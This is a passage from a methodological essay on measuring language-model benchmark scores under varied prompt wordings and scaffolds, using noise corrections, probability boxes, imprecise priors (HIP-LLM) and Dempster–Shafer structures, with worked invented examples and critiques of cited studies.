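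The study tested eight open-weight models with 7 to 34 billion parameters on 500 problems from each of three benchmarks: GSM8K (school arithmetic word problems), MMLU and MATH-Hard (harder mathematics). On average, about 20 rewordings of a problem passed the check, with a range of 3 to 92. The models answered each wording once, at temperature zero.

The gap between the low end and the high end averaged 74.7 points across the 24 pairs of model and benchmark. Phi-4, one of the two strongest models in the study, solved 467 of 500 GSM8K problems (93.4%) in the original wording. It solved 191 in every wording, which gives a low end of 38.2%, and 496 in at least one, which gives a high end of 99.2%.

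The two ranges differed widely in a small comparison in the same paper. Llama-3.1-8B answered 15 GSM8K problems with the original wording and with prompts from DSPy and GEPA, two programs that search for a good prompt. It scored 86.7%, 93.3% and 60.0%, a range of 33 points. BenchDrift's item-by-item range on the same problems was 26.7% to 100%, or 73 points. None of these figures is precise, because there were only 15 problems.

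One would expect differences of this size if no wording is consistently good or bad. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (Sadrieh, 2026), a master's thesis at the University of Potsdam, studied four models and found that a single prompt template was rarely the best or the worst on all examples. On average, 54% of the variability on individual examples came from the interaction between template and example, and on some tasks this exceeded 70%. When wordings succeed and fail on different items, the gains and losses largely cancel in each wording's overall score, but they add up in the item-by-item range.

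Whole-prompt scores can still differ a lot. Sadrieh cites Sclar and colleagues, who found that the largest gap between two formats of the same prompt was 76 points. The formats differed only in things like spacing and capital letters.

### What a low worst case can mean

It is tempting to read Phi-4's 38.2% as the score it would get from an unlucky choice of wording. But suppose a model answers each problem in 21 wordings (the original and 20 others), that each answer has a 95% chance of being right, and that the answers are independent. The chance that all 21 are right is

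$$0.95^{21} = 0.34.$$

Each wording would score about 95% if used for the whole benchmark, so the range over wordings would have almost no width apart from sampling error. But the low end of the item-by-item range would be 34%, which is below Phi-4's. A low worst case therefore doesn't necessarily mean that any one wording is bad.

It also depends heavily on how many wordings the evaluator tries. The same hypothetical model would have a low end of 81% with 3 rewordings per problem and below 1% with 92, the smallest and largest numbers of rewordings in the study. When Thakur and colleagues kept a random subset of the rewordings, a single one revealed 30% of the problems on which the model's result changed under the full set, five revealed 74%, and ten revealed 93%. Item-by-item ranges are therefore comparable only if they come from the same number of variants, and ideally the same kinds.

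The independence assumption is unrealistic. A hard problem tends to stay hard however it is worded, so the failures concentrate in fewer problems and the low end rises. If all the failures fell on the same 5% of problems, the low end would be 95%. The calculation shows how a low worst case could arise, but finding the cause of this one requires results for each kind of rewording.

Those results suggest that both explanations are partly right. Over all models and benchmarks, breaking a problem into smaller questions turned 48.9% of correct answers into wrong ones, and recasting it as a programming exercise did so for 41.2%. The programming version also turned 21.6% of wrong answers into right ones. The models averaged 59% on the original wordings, so the programming version would have scored roughly

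$$0.59 \times (1 - 0.412) + 0.41 \times 0.216 \approx 0.44.$$

This estimate is rough because BenchDrift didn't apply every rewording to every problem. A loss of about 15 points is substantial and would be an ordinary difference between configurations, but it is only a fifth of the 74.7-point gap.

Even the mildest change, to the whitespace, made 11.7% of correct answers wrong. If 20 changes this mild acted independently, only 8% of correct answers would survive all of them. In the data, about 23% survived the full set of rewordings, many of which were much more disruptive. A large part of the gap could therefore come from answers that flip after almost any change. Running the model at temperature zero doesn't rule this out, because it removes the randomness in choosing words but leaves the model's sensitivity to small differences in the input.

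Faulty rewordings could also reduce the low end, since one is enough to remove a problem from it. If 5% of the rewordings that passed the check had actually changed the answer or dropped a necessary fact, a model that never made a mistake would have a low end of about 36% with 20 rewordings per problem. In the paper's opening example, Phi-4 replies that it has insufficient information to solve a reworded problem about the thickness of some books. The paper prints only part of that rewording, so a reader can't tell whether it left out the measurements, which would make Phi-4's reply correct.

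Thakur and colleagues acknowledge that no human checked the rewordings or the marking. They repeated the analysis with other language models in those roles, and the average gap fell from 74.7 points to about 60, so the 74.7 figure depends partly on which models were used. The models' ranking by fragility hardly changed. Thakur and colleagues say the shifts lie within the confidence intervals for individual models, but those intervals extend at most 4.4 points either way, and average losses fell by 11.9 points.

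They also conclude that the best models' scores depend most on wording, because losses exceeded gains by more when the original score was higher (a correlation of 0.98). Much of this correlation is arithmetic, since a model that starts at 93% can gain at most 7 points but can lose 93. On GSM8K, the whole item-by-item range was narrower for the strongest models (61 points for Phi-4 and GPT-OSS-20B) than for Mistral-7B (88 points). On MATH-Hard, it was wider for GPT-OSS-20B (77 points) than for Mistral-7B (47 points), which failed more than half of the problems in every wording.

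### How noise widens a range

Sampling error also affects the ordinary range over configurations, because the lowest score is likely to be an unlucky one and the highest a lucky one. Suppose that five scaffolds all have the same true success rate of 55%, and that an evaluator runs each on its own 50 tasks. The standard error of each score is

$$\sqrt{0.55 \times 0.45 / 50} = 0.070,$$

or 7.0 points. The highest and lowest of five independent draws from a normal distribution differ by 2.33 standard deviations on average. The evaluator should therefore expect a range about 16 points wide, although the choice of scaffold makes no difference at all.

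The expected width, in percentage points, depends on the number of scaffolds and the number of tasks:

| Scaffolds, all with a true rate of 55% | 50 tasks each | 200 tasks each | 1,000 tasks each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 4 | 2 |
| 3 | 12 | 6 | 3 |
| 5 | 16 | 8 | 4 |
| 10 | 22 | 11 | 5 |
| 20 | 26 | 13 | 6 |

An evaluator who adds scaffolds without adding tasks gets a wider range from noise alone. Using the same tasks for every scaffold narrows the range, because an unusually easy set of tasks raises all the scores together. If the scores have a correlation of $\rho$, the expected width is $\sqrt{1-\rho}$ times the figure in the table. At $\rho = 0.5$, the 16 points become about 12.

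The 24-point range in the invented example is too wide to be explained by noise alone. The highest and lowest scores of three equally good scaffolds with 200 tasks each would differ by about 6 points on average. Subtracting the average squared standard error, 12, from the variance of the three scores, 144, approximately removes the noise. This leaves 132, so the standard deviation falls from 12.0 to 11.5 points, and a range narrowed in the same proportion would be about 23 points wide.

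Such a correction matters more in the τ-bench comparison. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* reports results for three models with each of the benchmark's four built-in scaffolds, on the same 15 tasks with one attempt per task.

| Scaffold | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| tool-calling | 73.3% | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| few-shot | 73.3% | 53.3% | 60.0% |
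| act | 66.7% | 60.0% | 66.7% |
| react | 53.3% | 46.7% | 40.0% |
| Width of range | 20.0 | 20.0 | 26.7 |

The researchers then ran Sonnet with tool-calling again, changing nothing. Its score rose from 73.3% to 86.7% because it completed two tasks it had failed the first time. The second score is higher than any in Sonnet's column. If they had published that run instead of the first, Sonnet's range would have been 33 points wide instead of 20.

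The rerun also gives a crude estimate of the noise. If the result on a task varies between attempts with variance $\sigma^2$, two attempts disagree with probability $2\sigma^2$. Two disagreements in 15 tasks imply an average $\sigma^2$ of about 0.067, which gives each score a standard error of $\sqrt{0.067/15}$, or 6.7 points. The highest and lowest scores of four equally good scaffolds would then differ by about 14 points on average on these same tasks. The observed widths of 20 to 27 points are larger, but the estimate rests on only two disagreements. The paper's tests of each model's best scaffold against its worst found no significant difference, with p-values between 0.29 and 0.45.

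There is some evidence of a real effect, because react came last for all three models. If the scaffolds were equally good and the errors for the three models were unrelated, the same scaffold would come last for all three about one time in 16. Someone choosing a scaffold for Sonnet would still do better to spend money on running more tasks than to rely on this table.

### Scaffolds that nobody has run

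A range can also be too narrow, because it covers only the configurations tested. A fourth scaffold, for example, may score outside the range of the first three. If the four are exchangeable, meaning that we can treat them as random draws from the same population, the fourth score is equally likely to rank first, second, third or last, whatever the distribution of scores in that population. It falls outside the range if it ranks first or last, so (ignoring ties) the probability is one half.

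For $k$ scaffolds already tested, the chance that the next one falls outside is

$$\frac{2}{k+1}.$$

An evaluator would need 19 scaffolds to bring the chance that the next one scores outside the observed range down to 10%, and 39 to bring it down to 5%. In the invented example, the fourth scaffold has a one-in-four chance of scoring above 66% and a one-in-four chance of scoring below 42%. If the evaluator tests three more scaffolds instead of one, the chance that all three score inside the range is one in five. These probabilities apply to observed scores, including noise, as long as the evaluator tests the new scaffolds in the same way as the old ones.

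Exchangeability is a strong assumption, and if it fails, the chance that a fourth scaffold exceeds 66% can be higher or lower than one in four. New scaffolds tend to build on older ones, and someone who tunes a scaffold for a particular model and set of tasks isn't drawing from the population that supplied A, B and C. In both cases the chance may be well above one in four. The chance is lower if the evaluator searched hard and kept the three best scaffolds from a long list. An evaluator who refuses to assign probabilities to scaffolds can't use the one-half figure either, and can't infer anything about a fourth scaffold from the range.

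Noise tends to make a published range too wide, while leaving out scaffolds can make it too narrow, and there is no reason for these errors to cancel. With a few scaffolds and 15 tasks, noise may account for most of the width, but with thousands of tasks the noise is negligible and the missing scaffolds are the main problem.

### The highest score as a lower bound

Untested scaffolds could only raise the model's best score, not lower it. The highest score in a test, after allowing for sampling error, is therefore a lower bound on what somebody could elicit from the model. In the invented example, the one-sided 95% lower limit for scaffold C is 60.5%, just above the 60% threshold. A simple correction for having picked the best of three scores reduces the limit to 58.9%. The data suggest that the model can exceed 60%, but they don't quite establish it.

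However many scaffolds give low scores, they cannot establish an upper bound on a model's score without assumptions about the scaffolds that nobody has run.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced time horizons, describes its results in an appendix as "a reasonable lower bound", since proper elicitation can make a very large difference to a model's abilities and the researchers put limited effort into it. Two models, o1 and the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet, each received two to three engineer-weeks of development. The others used the same scaffolding with minor changes at most. More than 80% of successful runs cost less than a tenth of what a human expert would have cost, so there was also room to use more computation on each task.

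The bound applies only to the tasks in the suite. The same paper found that success rates were lower on messier tasks, and it describes the suite as heavily skewed towards software engineering and machine-learning research. A published horizon may therefore understate what the model could do on the suite's tasks with a better scaffold, and also overstate what it can do in an ordinary job.

For its current measurements, METR tries a new model on a small development set of tasks, where it chooses a scaffold and fixes spurious failures. It then runs the model six times on each task in a separate, larger test set. The published figure is therefore the horizon for one chosen scaffold. The paper describes the results as lower bounds, but the web page doesn't repeat this.

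METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compares those two scaffolds with METR's defaults, ReAct and Triframe. In Triframe, the model proposes several actions at each step, rates them, and carries out the highest-rated one. Anthropic and OpenAI provide Claude Code and Codex for their own models, so those models might well perform better with them than with a general-purpose scaffold. Neither, however, seemed to outperform the defaults when measuring the horizons of Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, and earlier tests on a few other models had similar results. This makes it less likely that the published horizons for those models are far too low merely because the testers used the wrong off-the-shelf scaffold, but it is much weaker evidence about a scaffold that someone spends months building for one kind of task.

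## Probability boxes over scaffolds

In the invented results, the model almost certainly falls short of the 60% threshold with scaffold A and probably clears it with scaffold C. Neither the range from 42% to 66% nor the wider range from 35% to 73% shows how these chances differ by scaffold. A probability box, or p-box, keeps this information while leaving open which scaffold matters.

### Bounds on a cumulative curve

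A cumulative distribution function $F$ gives, for every value $x$, the probability that an uncertain quantity is at most $x$. Its curve climbs from 0 to 1 as $x$ increases. A p-box consists of a lower curve $\underline{F}$ and an upper curve $\overline{F}$, and it stands for every distribution whose curve stays between them:

$$\underline{F}(x) \le F(x) \le \overline{F}(x) \quad \text{for all } x.$$

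Ferson and Siegrist, in *Verified computation with probabilities*, also let the analyst constrain the mean, variance or shape of the distribution, which rules out some of the curves that would otherwise fit. They treat a single distribution as a p-box whose two curves coincide. They treat an interval as a p-box whose upper curve jumps from 0 to 1 at the lowest possible value and whose lower curve does so at the highest. This p-box allows every distribution that stays inside the interval, not just the uniform one.

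A p-box can be read in two ways, which Ferson (2007) illustrates with an example in *Rough but ready tools for calculations under variability and uncertainty*. It gives bounds on the probability that a quantity is at or below a chosen value. In the example, the chance that the quantity is 15 or less lies between 0 and 25%. The same p-box also gives bounds on any percentile, and here the 95th lies between 40 and 70. Ferson argues for p-boxes by accusing probability theory of lying, "saying more than you really know", and interval analysis of cowardice, "saying less than you know".

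### A long history of bounding probabilities

The idea of a probability box (p-box) is much older than the name. Ferson and Siegrist trace it to George Boole, who put interval bounds on probabilities in 1854. Chebyshev's inequality (1874) bounds a distribution when the analyst knows only its mean and variance. In 1935, Fréchet bounded the probabilities of combined events without assuming that the events were independent. In 1990, Williamson and Downs gave explicit algorithms for adding, subtracting, multiplying and dividing uncertain quantities when the analyst has only bounds on their cumulative distributions. In 2003, Ferson and colleagues gave formulas for building a p-box from limited information, such as a minimum, a maximum and a mean.

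Ferson and Siegrist call the resulting method probability bounds analysis. They regard it as a practical way to compute with the more general theory of imprecise probability, for which they cite Peter Walley's 1991 work. In that theory, an event has a lower and an upper probability. If a ticket pays one dollar when the event happens, the lower probability is the highest price at which a person would buy the ticket, and the upper probability is the lowest price at which they would sell it. An orthodox Bayesian has a single price and must be willing to buy or sell at that price. Walley showed that someone with two prices can be just as coherent, in the sense that no opponent can construct a set of bets that is sure to lose that person money.

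### Building the box

To build a p-box over scaffolds, an evaluator first fits a distribution for the true success rate under each scaffold. In the invented example, a normal distribution centred on the score, with the standard error as its standard deviation, is good enough. Giving the true rate a probability distribution is a Bayesian step that amounts to starting with no preference among success rates and updating on the 200 results.

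With score $s$ and standard error $SE$, the probability that the true rate exceeds 60% is

$$P(\text{rate} > 0.60) = 1 - \Phi\!\left(\frac{0.60 - s}{SE}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. For A, the threshold is 0.18 / 0.0349 = 5.2 standard errors above the score, and the probability is about one in eight million. For B, it is 0.05 / 0.0352 = 1.42 standard errors above, which gives 0.08. For C, it is 0.06 / 0.0335 = 1.79 standard errors below, which gives 0.96. The exact Bayesian calculation with a flat prior changes B's figure to 0.07 and leaves C's at 0.96, so the normal approximation does little harm.

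The evaluator then repeats this at every possible rate and takes the lowest and highest of the three cumulative curves:

$$\underline{F}(x) = \min\{F_A(x), F_B(x), F_C(x)\}, \qquad \overline{F}(x) = \max\{F_A(x), F_B(x), F_C(x)\}.$$

| Probability that the true rate is at most (invented data) | A | B | C | P-box | Equal-weight mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.28 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 to 0.28 | 0.09 |
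| 50% | 0.99 | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.00 to 0.99 | 0.36 |
| 55% | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.00 to 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 60% | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.04 | 0.04 to 1.00 | 0.65 |
| 65% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.38 | 0.38 to 1.00 | 0.79 |
| 70% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.88 to 1.00 | 0.96 |

Subtracting the 60% row from 1 gives a probability between 0 and 0.96 that the true rate exceeds 60%. The equal-weight mixture gives 0.35, the average of 0, 0.08 and 0.96, which is the chance that a scaffold picked at random from the three has a true rate above 60%. Suppose a ticket pays one dollar if the true rate exceeds 60%. Someone who bets by the mixture would buy or sell it for 35 cents, while someone who bets by the box would pay nothing for it and would not sell it for less than 96 cents.

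In the other direction, the box puts the median true rate between 42% and 66% and the 95th percentile between 48% and 72%.

Ferson and Siegrist recommend this kind of envelope when one of several distributions is correct but the analyst can't tell which. This fits the scaffold problem when the score should describe one particular scaffold and nobody has settled which. Ferson and Siegrist interpret the breadth of a box as ignorance and its slant as variability in the world. Here the slant also reflects ignorance, since the true rate with A is a fixed number and A's curve slopes only because the evaluator ran 200 tasks rather than thousands.

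Running more tasks therefore makes the curves steeper, but it can make the answer about a threshold slightly less informative. If the evaluator ran 2,000 tasks, ten times as many, and the three scores stayed the same, the probability of exceeding 60% would be practically 0 for A and B and practically 1 for C. The box would then give 0 to 1 instead of 0 to 0.96, because sampling error was the only reason C might have fallen short. With unlimited tasks, the edges would become vertical steps at 42% and 66%, and the p-box would be the plain range again. A p-box adds a description of the sampling error to the range, so it is most useful for small test suites.

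### What the box loses

Before the evaluator takes the envelope, the three fitted distributions form a credal set, which is a set of probability distributions with none preferred to the others. Many definitions also include every mixture of them. This doesn't change the bounds on an event's probability, because the probability under a mixture is a weighted average of the probabilities under A, B and C, so it lies between the lowest and highest of the three.

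The box contains far more distributions than the credal set did. Suppose a policy requires extra monitoring when the true rate lies between 50% and 60%. The probability of that is 0.01 with A, 0.84 with B and 0.04 with C, so the credal set gives 0.01 to 0.84. Someone who has only the box must work with

$$P(0.50 < \text{rate} \le 0.60) = F(0.60) - F(0.50),$$

where $F(0.60)$ can be anything from 0.04 to 1.00 and $F(0.50)$ anything from 0.00 to 0.99. A curve can follow the lower edge as far as 50% and then climb to the upper edge before 60%, which makes the probability practically 1. Another curve can stay level at 0.5 throughout, with half its probability below 50% and half above 60%, which makes it 0. No scaffold or mixture of scaffolds in the example could produce either curve, but both fit inside the box, so the bounds are 0 to 1.

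The box also doesn't show whether scaffold B was tested. B's curve lies between those of A and C at every possible success rate, so it never forms an edge, and testing only A and C would produce exactly the same box. Without B, however, the highest probability in the credal set for a rate between 50% and 60% would be at most 0.04.

The loss is harmless for some questions. The box exactly preserves the bounds on the probability of exceeding any single threshold, because it is built from cumulative probabilities. It also works for any quantity that only increases with the success rate. For instance, if the true rates equal the scores, the chance of solving five independent tasks in a row runs from $0.42^5$, or 1.3%, to $0.66^5$, or 12.5%. The loss matters for questions about a middle band, such as the monitoring rule.

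Stating the distribution's shape recovers most of the information needed for the monitoring rule. Ferson and Siegrist describe p-boxes for which the analyst knows the distribution's family and has intervals for its parameters. If the evaluator adds that the distribution is normal, with a mean between 42% and 66% and a standard deviation between 3.3 and 3.5 points, the probability of a rate between 50% and 60% lies between 0.01 and 0.87. These bounds are almost as tight as those from the credal set, and stating the shape adds only one sentence to a report.

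An evaluator can also lose information when combining several boxes. Suppose the invented example had a second test suite on which the order of the scaffolds reversed, so that the model scored 66% with A, 55% with B and 42% with C. Averaged over both suites, the scores would be 54%, 55% and 54%, and the choice of scaffold would hardly matter. But an evaluator who made one box per suite and then averaged the boxes would find that the mean rate could be anywhere from 42% to 66%, even ignoring sampling error. The lower end combines A's result on the first suite with C's result on the second, although no scaffold produced both. The evaluator can avoid this problem by averaging the suites for each scaffold before taking the envelope.

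Ferson and Siegrist stress that assumptions about dependence can matter greatly. If two quantities are each uniformly distributed between 1 and 25, the chance that their sum is below 10 is about 5% when they are independent, but it can be as high as one third when they are not. Their algorithms can compute bounds that are valid under any dependence, but these bounds are wide. In the two-suite example, the evaluator knows the dependence because the same scaffold produced both scores, so the wider bounds are unnecessary.

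For three scaffolds and one threshold, an evaluator would do better to print the three probabilities 0, 0.08 and 0.96, which take up less space than a box and lose no information. A box is more useful when there are hundreds of configurations or when the uncertainty feeds into a further calculation. For example, five uncertain inputs with three alternatives each make 243 combinations, and using one box per input spares the analyst from running them all.

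### Confidence bands and distributions over distributions

A confidence band looks like a p-box when plotted. Suppose an evaluator records how many tokens a model uses on each of 200 independent tasks with one scaffold, and plots the cumulative curve. A 95% Kolmogorov–Smirnov band works like a confidence interval for the whole curve at once, and assumes nothing about the shape of the distribution. Here it extends about 0.10 above and below the curve. With 2,000 tasks it would extend only 0.03.

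The p-box over scaffolds has no such confidence level. Its edges are the fitted curves for A and C. Like the plain range, it covers only the scaffolds tested, and it does not shrink to a single curve as the evaluator adds tasks. Ferson and Siegrist sometimes use Kolmogorov–Smirnov bands to make a p-box, so a reader can't tell from the drawing what the edges mean. An evaluator who publishes a p-box should state whether its edges come from sampling, a list of alternatives, or both.

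A p-box assigns no weights to the distributions it contains, so it gives no reason to treat a curve near the middle as more likely than one near the edge. Analysts who want a distribution over distributions use second-order probability, which Ferson lists as a separate method. With a weight of one third on each scaffold, the probability of exceeding 60% would be 0, 0.08 or 0.96, each with a chance of one third, and would average 0.35. The p-box gives only the range from 0 to 0.96, and the midpoint, 0.48, has no special status.

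Ferson and Siegrist describe a case in which people added probabilities to a problem that did not mention them. Someone asked a risk-analysis mailing list about the sum of two quantities, one between 2 and 4 and the other between 3 and 5. Half of the respondents assumed that the quantities were independent and uniformly distributed, which gave a triangular distribution with more than two thirds of its probability between 6.1 and 7.9. The other half answered that the sum lies between 5 and 9. Ferson and Siegrist prefer the interval because nothing in the question makes a sum near 7 more likely than one near 5. They don't object to probabilities based on evidence, and they accept that ignorance is sometimes small enough to neglect.

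### Imprecise priors in HIP-LLM

*A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) presents cumulative envelopes for real models. Its framework, HIP-LLM, draws on software reliability engineering and estimates the chance that a model will complete a given number of future tasks without failure. The envelopes cover a range of prior beliefs rather than a range of scaffolds.

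HIP-LLM divides a model's work into domains, such as coding, and each domain into subdomains. If $\theta_{ij}$ is the success rate in subdomain $j$ of domain $i$, then the success rates for the domain and for the model as a whole are

$$p_i = \sum_j \Omega_{ij}\,\theta_{ij}, \qquad p_L = \sum_i W_i\, p_i.$$

The weights $\Omega_{ij}$ and $W_i$ describe how often users give the model each kind of task. The chance of completing the next $n$ tasks without a failure is $p_L^n$.

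Subdomains within a domain share a prior distribution for their success rates, so results in one also inform the estimates for the others. This prior has a mean $\mu$ and a strength $\nu$, which determines how closely the subdomains should resemble one another. Both are uncertain, and four numbers, $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$, describe the assessor's beliefs about them. HIP-LLM needs only an interval for each of these numbers, where an ordinary Bayesian analysis needs an exact value. In the main experiments, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues used intervals of 1 to 12 for $a$ and $b$, and 1 to 25 for $c$ and $d$. They calculated the updated distribution for 160 combinations in each domain, then took the lowest and highest values of the cumulative curves at every point, as in the envelope of A, B and C. Since 160 combinations can miss the most extreme ones, the full envelope may be slightly wider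 than the published one.

They introduce the idea with a coin that lands heads three times in ten tosses. The prior is a beta distribution with parameters $\alpha$ and $\beta$, each between 1 and 3, and the updated estimate of the chance of heads is

$$\frac{3 + \alpha}{10 + \alpha + \beta}.$$

This ranges from 4/14, or 0.29, when $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 3$, to 6/14, or 0.43, when $\alpha = 3$ and $\beta = 1$. The range printed in the paper, 0.31 to 0.38, is only half the correct width, apparently by mistake.

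With more data, the choice of prior soon matters little. The same set of priors applied to scaffold B's 110 successes in 200 tasks gives estimates from 54.4% to 55.4%, a spread of one point, while changing the scaffold moves the score by 24 points. In a simulation by Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues with 1,900 tasks and the correct usage weights, the median estimates under different priors ran from 57.4% to 58.2%. The true rate of 58.6% was higher than all of them, though inside the widest 90% interval. So an envelope over priors can be narrow and still miss the truth, because it does not remove sampling error. For 19,000 simulated tasks with correct weights, the same paper reports medians between 57.8% and 58.0% and a 90% interval from 58.3% to 60.2%. These figures can't all be right, because a median can't fall outside its own 90% interval.

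HIP-LLM can also lose information, much as a p-box does. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues imagine an assessor who expects a success rate between 80% and 90%, with confidence worth 30 to 100 observations. They convert this into intervals of 24 to 90 for $a$ and 3 to 20 for $b$, and the method allows every combination of the two. With $a = 24$ and $b = 20$, the expected success rate is 24/44, or 55%, which the assessor had ruled out. Keeping the original pairs of expected rate and confidence would avoid this.

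### Usage weights and missing scaffolds

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues ran their experiments on two coding datasets and two reading datasets. MBPP contains basic Python problems, and DS-1000 data-science problems. BoolQ has yes-or-no questions about short passages, and RACE-H has multiple-choice reading questions at high-school level. They tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 3.5, starting every task in a fresh session.

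Changing the usage weights had a much larger effect on some models than on others. The authors varied the share of RACE-H within the reading domain and drew a separate envelope for each share. Applying the same shares to the accuracies in their results table gives these averages:

| Share of RACE-H | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 87% | 89% |
| 51.7% | 72% | 87% |
| 90% | 59% | 85% |

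GPT-4o's accuracy was 90.9% on BoolQ and 55.2% on RACE-H, so its average depends heavily on the mix of tasks. Sonnet's accuracy was 90.0% and 84.0%. The calculation is the same as for scaffolds in ordinary use, with kinds of task in place of scaffolds. If nobody knew the share of each kind, GPT-4o's success rate in the domain could be anywhere from 55% to 91%, apart from sampling error, which is a wider range than in the invented example. The paper does not combine the three envelopes into one box.

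These figures, though, may not belong to the right models. On RACE-H, the results table ranks Haiku highest, at 85.9%, and GPT-4o lowest, but the text describing the envelopes ranks Haiku lowest and GPT-4o second highest. Sharing information between subdomains could reverse a small difference, but not one of 31 points. The text and the table also disagree on both coding datasets, and a later experiment gives Sonnet 47.1% on MBPP, which is GPT-4o's figure in the table. Some entries may be in the wrong columns. The table also conflicts with the headline results. With the paper's own weights, it implies an overall success rate of about 68% for GPT-4o, whereas the paper puts all four models between 80% and 87%. The paper is therefore not a reliable basis for ranking these models, but the arithmetic of the weights still holds for any model that is strong on one kind of task and weak on another.

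The paper comes closest to varying the configuration when it changes the rule for success. On 257 MBPP problems, Sonnet solved 47.1% when only its first attempt counted and 49.4% when success on any of three attempts counted. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues plot an envelope for each rule and observe that the two overlap substantially. They do not combine the envelopes, whose outer edges would form a p-box over the two configurations.

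The HIP-LLM paper does not apply its method to scaffolds either. It assumes that the outcome of one task does not affect the next, and it excludes agentic workflows in which memory or tool use links successive tasks. For those, it suggests treating a whole session as a single trial that either succeeds or fails. The invented results could be treated this way if each scaffold starts every task afresh. An evaluator could then run the HIP-LLM calculation separately for A, B and C and take the envelope of all the resulting curves. With 200 tasks per scaffold and priors like those in the coin example, this would move the edges of the box by only about a point.

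Entering the scaffolds as three subdomains of one domain would be simpler, but it would bring back the assumption the box was supposed to avoid. The shared prior treats subdomains as draws from a common population and pulls their estimates towards one another. The domain's success rate then depends on usage weights that the evaluator doesn't have.

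## Dempster–Shafer structures when part of the usage is known

The range from 42% to 66% suits a regulator who has no idea which scaffolds people use, but a regulator may have partial information. Suppose, in the same invented example, that the regulator asks every company that deploys the model which scaffold it runs. Half of the deployments definitely use B. Another 30% rely on a product that can run either A or B, and the companies don't know which. The companies behind the last 20% never reply, so those deployments could use any of the three scaffolds.

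A Dempster–Shafer structure can represent this partial knowledge because it assigns probability to sets of possibilities as well as to single ones. The mathematics comes from Dempster's 1967 paper *Upper and Lower Probabilities Induced by a Multivalued Mapping*, which starts from a probability distribution over one collection (here, the deployments) and links each member to a set of possible values (here, the scaffolds it may use). This gives a lower and an upper probability for any claim about those values. Glenn Shafer developed the idea into a general theory of evidence in a 1976 book.

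### Masses, belief and plausibility

The mass $m(S)$ of a set of scaffolds $S$ is the share of deployments for which the regulator knows that the scaffold is in $S$ and knows nothing more precise. Masses add up to 1, and the empty set has none. In the invented survey,

$$m(\{B\}) = 0.5, \qquad m(\{A,B\}) = 0.3, \qquad m(\{A,B,C\}) = 0.2.$$

The 0.3 on $\{A,B\}$ does not mean 0.15 on each. It leaves the split completely open.

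For a claim that is true of the scaffolds in a set $H$, the belief and plausibility are

$$\mathrm{Bel}(H) = \sum_{S \subseteq H} m(S), \qquad \mathrm{Pl}(H) = \sum_{S \cap H \neq \emptyset} m(S).$$

Belief is the mass that must support the claim, and plausibility is the mass that could. Zadeh and Ralescu (2013), in *On the Combinability of Evidence in the Dempster-Shafer Theory*, explain both by counting individuals in a database whose entries can be sets. Belief corresponds to the number who certainly satisfy a query, and plausibility to the number who possibly do. The survey has the same structure, with deployments as the individuals.

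| Claim about a deployment (invented data) | Scaffolds for which it is true | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| It uses A | A | 0 | 0.5 |
| It uses B | B | 0.5 | 1 |
| Its score is above 50% | B, C | 0.5 | 1 |
| Its score is above 60% | C | 0 | 0.2 |

So, ignoring sampling error, between half and all of the deployments score above 50%, and at most a fifth score above 60%. Only the companies that never replied could be using C, and none of them is known to use it.

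The average score over deployments is lowest if every uncertain deployment uses the worst scaffold in its set, and highest if each uses the best:

$$0.5 \times 55 + 0.3 \times 42 + 0.2 \times 42 = 48.5,$$
$$0.5 \times 55 + 0.3 \times 55 + 0.2 \times 66 = 57.2.$$

This assumes that each deployment counts equally and handles the same kind of tasks. With the survey, the bounds are 8.7 points apart, compared with 24 without it. The upper bound is below the 60% threshold, so the average score in use is too, which the range alone could not show. The survey does not change the estimate of what the model can do at its best.

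The companies that never replied contribute 0.2 × 24, or 4.8 points, to the remaining width, and the users of the two-scaffold product contribute 0.3 × 13, or 3.9. Getting the missing replies could therefore narrow the bounds more, although those companies account for fewer deployments.

### What could still move the bounds

With 200 tasks per scaffold, sampling error is large enough to change the verdict. The upper bound weights B's score by 0.8 and C's by 0.2, so its standard error is at most 0.8 × 3.5 + 0.2 × 3.3, or about 3.5 points. Allowing 1.96 standard errors raises the upper bound to 64% and reduces the lower bound to about 42%. With 2,000 tasks per scaffold and the same scores, the margin would be about 2.2 points and the upper bound would stay just below 60%.

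An unlisted scaffold is harder to handle. If the companies that didn't reply might use something other than A, B or C, the regulator has no score for it and can only safely bound the score for that 20% between 0% and 100%. The average could then be anywhere from 40.1% to 64%.

The masses themselves may also be uncertain. *Constructing Probability Boxes and Dempster-Shafer Structures* (Ferson, Kreinovich and colleagues, 2003) points out that a Dempster–Shafer structure is imprecise about values but assigns a precise mass to each set. If the regulator had surveyed a random sample of 100 deployments instead of all of them, the 50% for B would have a standard error of 5 points, which the structure would not show.

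### Between a range and a full set of weights

The plain range is the special case with all the mass on $\{A,B,C\}$, as if nobody had replied to the survey. If everybody had replied in full, all the mass would be on single scaffolds, and the structure would be an ordinary probability distribution over them. Partial records fall between these two cases.

An analyst who wants a single figure could split each uncertain share evenly, which gives an average score of 52.9%, but the survey doesn't support an even split over any other. Manchingal, Bradley and colleagues (2025) argue in *Epistemic Artificial Intelligence is Essential for Machine Learning Models* that Bayesian models cannot naturally represent evidence about sets, because probability has to be divided among individual outcomes. That is a little too strong for this example, since a Bayesian could treat the split between A and B as another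 unknown and give it a prior distribution. The analyst would have to supply that prior, though, and the average would partly depend on it.

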